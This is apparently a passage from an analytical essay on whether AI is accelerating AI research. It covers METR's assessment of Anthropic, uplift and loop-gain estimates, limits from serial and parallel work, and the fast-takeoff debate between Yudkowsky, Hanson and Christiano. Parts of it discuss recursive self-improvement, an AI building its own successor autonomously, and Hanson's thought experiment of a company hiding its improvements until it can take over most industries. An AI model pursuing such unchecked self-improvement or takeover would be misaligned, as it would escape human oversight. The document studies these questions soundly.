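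There is another reason to expect shorter runs. A long run is stuck with the algorithms that researchers had when it began, so at some point a company does better to wait and start later. Suppose that the model must be ready on a fixed date, the run lasts L years, and algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate of g a year. Ignoring better chips, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

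L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is 1.1, and the company should not train for more than about 11 months. If progress were ten times as fast, the limit would be 33 days. Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2025 that also included better hardware, and expected frontier training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

Both arguments show that training time need not stay at three months during an explosion, but they are less informative about the other parts of a round. If experiments and training in the one-year example both became ten times as fast, they would take one month together, but evaluation and deployment would still take two, so the whole round would be only four times as fast. A company could skip some of that wait by using a new model for its own research before releasing it, but it would risk relying on a system it hadn't fully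 tested.

Forecasts that ignore how long each round takes may therefore be too fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. In their calculation, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about two weeks. The last four doublings together take about three months, the length of one present-day training run. The AI systems doing the research could benefit in time from those gains only if training runs were much shorter by then or the gains didn't require a new model.

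### Work that has to happen in order

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, reaches a related conclusion in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Economic models allow for duplicated effort, but in them, enough researchers could still speed up progress by any amount. With a λ of 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers would make discovery a thousand times as fast, and a year's progress would take about nine hours. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

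He adds a limit on how much work researchers can usefully do at the same time:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs) and (the inputs that the company can use in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, which includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If a company has enough chips to run a million agents but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the company finds a better way to organise them.

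The effect of automating research with AI then depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If it lags behind the number of researchers but improves faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, and that nobody can forecast its timing from past growth rates alone.

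Trammell sees two obstacles for AI research. The first is that a million AI researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This should be easier for AI agents than for people, since agents can start with identical knowledge and share everything they record. The second is that copies of one model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

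The other obstacle is what he calls the serial depth of experiments. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues more generally that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, need a chain of dependent steps that parallel hardware can't shorten efficiently.

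Faster kernels can shorten each experiment, which extra researchers can't do. Suppose a new training method takes 20 experiments to get right, each designed from the result of the last. If each experiment takes four days of computing and three of preparation and analysis, the project lasts 140 days whether the company assigns ten agents to it or ten thousand, unless the agents are clever enough to need fewer experiments. Kernels that halve the computing time would cut the project to 100 days. Trammell similarly argues that faster chips shorten each chain of work, whereas having more chips mostly lets a company run more chains at once.

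Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small model faster, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Amazon's kernel search can't fill this gap because its developers didn't vary the number of agents, so they couldn't see when adding another stops helping.

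## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders can rarely check how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build it. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic kept most of the supporting evidence secret.

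### What METR saw

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The data included models that Anthropic had not released, which matters because the company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR knew when each model became available to most employees, so released and unreleased models can be placed on the same timeline. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

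*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose where the redactions mattered, and it warned that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its main conclusion is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a result that others can reproduce.

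### A wide range around two

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

The public part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
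|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

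Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a period of fairly slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly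 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

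### How METR arrived at 80%

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2.

This share is a judgement that METR describes as substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also considered other causes, such as hiring, which one Anthropic researcher said was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

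The public report includes only fragments of the case for crediting AI. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said that with AI they now try far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the account doesn't show how much faster the models improved as a result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

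*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation in a new entry on the METR assessment. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. A similar change is visible in public data on Anthropic's models in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

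This fits METR's view that something other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. It also means that the persistence of the faster pace is weak evidence of AI's role, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR had far more data than any outside critic, and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation for October 2026, but the public data aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Estimates of AI's share also depend heavily on which other factors are counted. Tadepalli's calculation put it below 50% after allowing for added compute.

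### What "well-specified tasks" leaves out

Writing a faster kernel has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Research also involves decisions that are not well specified, such as which question to use a week of chip time on and when to abandon an idea. AI could improve twice as fast at writing kernels without improving twice as fast at these decisions.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can complete in real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. At that ratio, a benchmark estimate of 40 hours would correspond to a little over an hour of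 real work at OpenAI.

These ratios depend on how Naam converts index scores into task lengths, so the exact numbers are open to dispute. His more important finding for the pace of progress is that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks overstates the acceleration on ordinary research work. METR's tests of public models don't settle this, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI R&D capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

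### The companies' own figures

AI companies have published figures larger than twofold. Anthropic gave two of the figures below in an October securities filing and a third in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's figure is from July.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Who wrote the code, not who chose what to build |
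| Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 | Volume of code, not its value |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February | Division of labour under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| The share of OpenAI's research compute running internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months | An input to research, not a result |

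None of these figures measures progress. OpenAI's, for instance, shows that its staff found the agents worth running, but even after a 100-fold increase from a very small share, most of the compute could still be going to other things.

### What more code implies about research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster research should be if a company produces far more code. He started from an earlier Anthropic figure, that the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

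Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it took half of the working day before AI, and AI doesn't help at all with the other half. In the simplest economic model:

research uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

Kwa's uplift is serial, meaning that AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything. This speedup is worth more than having 2.8 times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

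The uplift hardly changes, at about 2.8 or 2.9, whether code and other work are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) or good ones (σ = 2). If they are poor substitutes, researchers must now spend less of their time on code, so AI must have sped up their coding a lot for them to produce 8 times as much code. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more time on code, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

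There are good reasons to lower this estimate:

- AI may write more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this would bring the uplift down to about 2.
- Some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues now build web pages to display their data, which they would never have bothered to write by hand.
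- Researchers may spend too much time on code because writing it with AI is fun.
- AI probably speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly. Kwa's model of this gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

But AI presumably also helps with some work besides coding. A speed-up of only 1.3 times on that work would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

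The same model gives much less certain results for the newer 45-fold figure. The two figures use different baselines, so the comparison is only rough.

| How easily code replaces other work | Uplift from 8× code | Uplift from 45× code | Coding speed-up needed for 45× | Time now spent on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.7× | 3.7× | 550× | 4% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 2.8× | 6.7× | 45× | 50% |
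| Well (σ = 2) | 2.9× | 12× | 23× | 96% |

Kwa's estimate was robust because of a mathematical coincidence near 8, which no longer holds at 45. The top and bottom rows are also hard to believe, since they require staff to write code 550 times as fast or to do almost nothing else. More likely, much of the extra code adds little to research, so the volume of code becomes a worse measure of research as it rises.

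Research speeds up by less than the uplift in labour, because it also needs compute. With Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### Asking researchers

Anthropic has also polled its staff about their productivity. In the best-known poll, taken on the company's Slack around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the median answer among 130 people was a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Without those details, the figure could mean that staff finished particular tasks four times as fast, or that they achieved four times as much, which is a far stronger claim. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its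 small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders about AI's effect on their work, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed rises more than value because people use AI for many tasks that would have taken too long by hand to be worth doing. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated an increase of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

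Those answers may be too high as well. METR's staff, who know that people tend to overestimate AI's help, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

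A controlled experiment would be better, and METR ran one in early 2025. Developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That result is now out of date, and repeating the experiment has become difficult. METR (2026) explained in February that its newer study tends to leave out the tasks where developers expect AI to help most, and probably leaves out keen AI users too. Its estimates of the speedup are therefore likely to be too low. Surveys probably give estimates that are too high, so the true speedup may lie between the two.

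By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### How a tenfold uplift fits a twofold acceleration

Cotra estimates the uplift at about tenfold by working backwards from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled, rather than by relying on polls.

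Progress comes from training compute as well as from better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up mainly the algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress due to algorithms at perhaps 60% to 80%. Suppose it is 60%, and the other 40% continues at its old pace. For the total to double, algorithmic progress must become 2.67 times as fast:

0.4 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by some factor speeds up discovery only by the square root of that factor. Speeding up discovery 2.67 times then requires 2.67², or about 7, times the labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup and gets 4 to 9 times the labour.

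She then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. She thinks it may have to be about ten after several months, though she calls that number very uncertain.

The same reasoning explains why an early speed-up can seem to disappear. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

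Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the acceleration she starts from and on AI's share of it. The table repeats the first two steps of her calculation for several cases, assuming algorithms account for 60% of progress and making no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share of it | Acceleration of algorithmic progress from AI | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
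| 2× | 100% | 2.7× | 7.1× |
| 2× | 80% | 2.3× | 5.4× |
| 2× | 50% | 1.8× | 3.4× |
| 1.4× | 80% | 1.5× | 2.4× |
| 3× | 80% | 3.7× | 13× |

Every row is consistent with some part of METR's report or with a published criticism of it. Cotra finds it striking that her figure of ten is so close to the staff's figure of twelve. But her inputs are so uncertain that she could just as easily have reached three or thirteen, so the agreement is little evidence that either figure is right.

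The estimates of uplift are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Period | Uplift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | 1.4–2× in value, 3× in speed | 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies |
| Anthropic's survey | March 2026 | 4× | 130-person Slack poll |
| Kwa | April to June 2026 | About 2.5× | Volume of code at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's later polls | October 2026 | 12× | Emoji votes on Slack |
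| Cotra | October 2026 | About 10× | Calculation from METR's twofold acceleration |

The autumn figures are much higher than the spring ones. Some of the increase is probably real, because Anthropic's models improved a great deal in between. But no method in the table was used in both spring and autumn, so the size of the real increase is unknown.

### The loop gain with newer figures

The earlier estimate of the loop gain, 0.56, was based on a fourfold uplift over a 16-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability and uplift have both risen since. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, at 174. That is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that gave its users little if any research uplift.

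The uplift may also have arrived late. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) re-analyses METR's graph using a recent trend of 29 points a year. The right-hand column below gives the figures if all the uplift came with the last 29 points and Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's. The other two factors in the loop keep their earlier values of 1 and 6.5.

| Uplift | Loop gain, spread over 44 points | Loop gain, all in the last 29 points |
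|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10× | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 12× | 0.37 | 0.56 |

A tenfold uplift therefore doesn't imply a stronger loop than the earlier estimate did. Researchers are getting much more help, but providing it took many more points of capability. With a 29-point rise in capability, the uplift would have to be about 87-fold for the loop gain to reach 1.

These figures are calculated as if the uplift raised all research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, every number in the table halves.

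METR's acceleration offers a second way to estimate the loop gain, without using any survey. When the loop gain is below 1, feedback eventually raises the pace of progress by a fixed factor:

long-run pace = pace without feedback / (1 − loop gain)

If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, it has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.44. At the same share, the loop gain is 0.24 for the 1.4-fold acceleration and 0.60 for METR's highest figure of 2.9.

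This calculation assumes that there was no feedback before October 2025. If the loop gain was already 0.2 by then, it is now 0.56 instead of 0.44. The calculation also assumes that the pace has settled. A loop with a gain above 1 would pass through a twofold acceleration as it sped up, and a single measurement at that moment would look the same as one from a loop that had settled at that pace.

Both methods suggest a loop gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, below the level at which acceleration sustains itself, but they don't rule out a higher gain. If the return to research were 2.1, the highest value considered earlier, the 0.52 in the table would become 1.08. The averages could also hide a sharp recent rise in the uplift from each new point.

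### A jump or a lasting change of pace

The figure of 1.9 comes from fitting one line to the data before October 2025 and a steeper line to the data after it. Claude Mythos Preview scored unusually well, so a single jump might explain much of the difference in slope. Anthropic attributed that jump to human research, after interviewing the people involved to check that AI had not helped significantly.

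The distinction matters for what happens next. Suppose scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points in the year after.

| Pattern | October 2025 to October 2026 | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 points | 15 points |
| A lasting change to a faster pace | 29 points | 29 points |
| A pace that doubles every year | 29 points | 58 points |

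Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Mythos and no other change. That case is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included, because they kept scoring above the old trend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay suggests a combination. A jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before, fits METR's points quite well. On this reading, most of the acceleration is still a lasting change, but the 1.9 overstates it.

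The data therefore fit a lasting change better than a jump alone, but the evidence for a pace that keeps rising is much weaker. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) suggests that a twofold acceleration this year may lead to a fourfold and then an eightfold one. That would happen if the loop gain rose above 1. With a loop gain of 0.44, the acceleration would level off at about 1.8. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell these paths apart. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but that doesn't show that the pace is still rising.

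### How much of this comes from kernels

The public evidence does not separate kernel work from other research. METR's estimates cover all of Anthropic's progress, the code figures cover all of its code, and the surveys cover whatever work the staff were doing. Even the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test measures skill at that task rather than a contribution to any released model.

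It is possible to put a rough limit on the direct effect. An acceleration from 15 to 29 points a year adds 14 points. On the earlier estimate that 6.5 points correspond to a 2.72-fold rise in effective compute, those 14 points are worth about an 8.6-fold rise. Faster kernels could supply only a small part of that:

| Kernel gain across a whole training run | Points added | Share of the extra 14 points |
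|---|---|---|
| 1% (AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini) | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 1.38× (utilisation from 40% to 55%) | 2.1 | 15% |
| 2.5× (utilisation from 40% to the theoretical peak) | 6.0 | 43% |

The gain in the last row is not achievable in practice, and each gain could happen only once. Faster training kernels therefore realistically explain at most about a seventh of one year's acceleration, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic gained even that much. Some of the effect may already be included in the compute growth that METR ruled out as a cause, depending on whether METR counted the operations that Anthropic's chips performed or the hours that they ran.

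Faster kernels could also have helped indirectly, by speeding up experiments and letting the same chips run more AI agents. No one outside Anthropic can estimate that effect from published figures. The company could narrow the range of possible effects by disclosing its average chip utilisation before and after October 2025, which would reveal very little about its algorithms to rivals.

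## What has to change in the fast-takeoff argument

Faster kernels could help cause a fast takeoff by speeding up the research that leads to the next model. They could also be a sign that one is coming, because an AI system that beats experts at writing kernels may soon beat them at the rest of AI research. These two claims need different evidence, and the best-known early advocate of a fast takeoff rejected the idea that faster code could cause one.

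### What earlier forecasters expected from faster code

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI system could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed everything else. Yudkowsky thought it could, in weeks or hours. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he predicted that once an AI could improve itself, each improvement would lead to others until it came close to the limits of its hardware.

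But he didn't expect faster code to start the cascade. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, considered an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Suppose it runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster, which lets it find 20% more optimisations in the same time. Its total gain is then:

20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

Yudkowsky summed this up as "k < 1", where k, an early version of the loop gain, is the size of each gain relative to the one before. A kernel that AI has sped up gives the same answers in less time, much like a program that has been through this compiler.

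Yudkowsky was interested in systems that redesign the algorithms they think with, and he knew that even these could stall. His example was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for inventing new rules, and could revise all of them. It became champion at a war game without ever having played a human. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules.

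Hanson doubted that a small team or a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his thought experiment about UberTool, a company whose tools help improve each other. It plans to keep its improvements secret until it can take over most industries. Hanson pointed out that tools often improve each other, but that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

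Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 they showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

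Kernel work fits this description well, and so does the NanoGPT speedrun, where most of the recent gains were small. Hanson also thought that one competitor was more likely to pull ahead if quality depended on a few crucial choices and rivals learned little about each other's work. Kernels depend on many small choices, and public code spreads the best methods quickly. But AI weakens his explanation, because a single company can now run many agents to do much of the community's work. Copies of one model may still have a narrower range of ideas than the same number of people.

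Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he compares a one-off speed-up to buying a $10,000 bond and spending the $500 interest every year. The owner is a little richer, but the money compounds only if he reinvests the interest. Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to add something from outside and see whether the rate of improvement rises. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future would barely help Intel's engineers improve chips faster. In the comments Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AI systems would not take off.

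The same test applies to kernels. Suppose a company received today all the kernels its engineers would otherwise have written by 2028, and its chip utilisation rose from 40% to 55%. That would be a one-time gain equal to about three and a half months of algorithmic progress. If the company instead received the AI model it would otherwise have had in 2028, its research might become several times faster, and the next model would also arrive sooner.

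In 2018, Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual progress, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces back to Hanson's view. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has a huge effect on the world. He therefore expected many smaller useful gains along the way. Yudkowsky later objected that a small change in design can have a very large effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our impact.

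Gradual progress can still be very fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and Christiano counted that as part of a slow takeoff. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 review, describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, which roughly meets the definition of a fast takeoff used here.

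A faster kernel counts towards the software-only explosion that Forethought considers possible, but so does every other way to make AI cheaper to train or run. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano and Forethought could all have accepted today's kernel results without changing their forecasts much.

Recent measurements are harder to reconcile with another of Yudkowsky's claims. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that can improve other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to improve at anything like a human pace. METR estimates a twofold acceleration for Anthropic, which is neither. Yudkowsky could reply that people still direct most of the research, so his claim hasn't really been tested yet.

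### How far a kernel speed-up should move a forecast

If nearly everyone expected AI to get good at kernels, its success can't tell us much about who is right. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if a fast takeoff is coming / probability if it is not)

Suppose you think a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and AI systems then learn to speed up kernels. If you thought this had a 90% chance of happening if a fast takeoff was coming and an 80% chance if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 4, which raises your estimate to only about 22%. An observation four times as likely if a fast takeoff was coming as if it wasn't would make the odds even and raise your estimate from 20% to 50%.

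| Belief before | After a kernel speed-up (ratio of 1.125) | After an observation with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 80% |

The 8% and 20% come from a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Respondents estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. A tripled growth rate is not the same as a fast takeoff, but these estimates are reasonable starting points for an example.

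Repeating the calculation for every new kernel result would be a mistake, because the results aren't independent. Once one AI system has beaten expert code, others will probably do so whether or not a takeoff is coming, so the later results add very little evidence. Treating ten results as independent, each with a ratio of 1.125, would wrongly raise a 20% belief to 45%. A larger speed-up also adds little if it mostly reflects a slower baseline.

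Failure at kernel optimisation would have been more informative than success. On the same numbers, a 20% belief would have fallen to 11% if AI systems had been bad at it, because a system that can't improve code with a clear and quick test is unlikely to automate the rest of AI research.

The result depends most on the 0.8, the probability that AI would beat experts at writing kernels without a fast takeoff. Someone who had expected this only from AI close to general research ability might have put the probability at 0.3. The ratio would then be 3, and a 20% belief in a fast takeoff would rise to 43%. People who disagree about kernels as evidence therefore disagree mainly about how much general ability it takes to write them.

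Some other observations might have a ratio of 4 or more. The clearest would be progress that kept speeding up at a company that had stopped adding chips and staff. No leading company is likely to stop buying chips to test this, but researchers could look for progress that is faster than growth in chips and staff can explain.

A repeat of METR's speedrun test could also provide strong evidence. If each new model started from its predecessor's best code and gained more than the predecessor had on the same budget, the easy improvements would not be running out, which would be surprising if the apple-picking model were right.

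Another candidate is an AI system that discovers something as important as the transformer, which other researchers then use in large models. This would show that AI can open up new lines of research as well as finish existing ones.

The twofold acceleration METR reported is better evidence for a fast takeoff than any kernel result, but hiring or a change in training methods might explain some of it. If such an acceleration were twice as likely before a fast takeoff as otherwise, seeing it would raise a 22% probability of a fast takeoff to 36%.

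Full automation of AI research would be even stronger evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Even with full automation, a takeoff would not be certain. Forethought thinks the software loop is only about as likely as not to accelerate by itself.

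### Narrow and broad capabilities

Few jobs are as easy to check as kernel-writing, so AI may get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues add this possibility to their model by splitting AI capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms. Broad capabilities are the ones that produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so algorithms can improve at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities do not:

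growth rate of broad capabilities = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency × response of broad capabilities to efficiency

Suppose that with each 1% rise in efficiency, the narrow loop raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%, but the response of broad capabilities to efficiency gains falls by 0.3% because the remaining jobs are harder to learn. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, the company's training logs would show algorithms improving 1.58 times as fast as at the start, but its customers would see broad capabilities growing at only 79% of their original rate.

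Cunningham and colleagues find this pattern plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. More compute may be enough for them to do the same at optimising AI algorithms, while much practical work may depend on data that companies don't have. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate before broad ones. Whether that would count as a fast takeoff depends on how many human abilities "far superhuman" has to cover.

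They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. A system optimising only for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that lets a model learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while people use it. That model could then learn jobs for which little training data exists.

### Does skill at kernels carry over to research?

Kernels are a small part of even the narrow category, which also includes designing models, choosing training data and deciding which experiments to run. One reason to expect skill at kernel optimisation to carry over to these other tasks is that much of AI research follows the same steps. An agent forms a guess, changes the code, runs a test and interprets the result. Recursive's system, for instance, used one kind of search for both kernels and training methods.

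AI also seems to be getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by Claude and by human researchers in AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones. These results are better evidence of general research ability than a kernel score, although one good decision or idea is much less than a successful project.

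Automating a routine task can also change the rest of the work. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler gives the example of automatic differentiation, which calculates how a model's error depends on each of its parameters. Researchers once worked this out by hand for each type of model. Once software did it, many more people could try new designs. Drexler thinks tools for generating kernels could similarly help new designs run at large scale. But he writes that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, and that a revolution would require removing all of them.

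The case against carry-over is that AI's skills are still very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who described four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Skill doesn't carry over reliably even between similar tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's kernel task but lost to it on training code.

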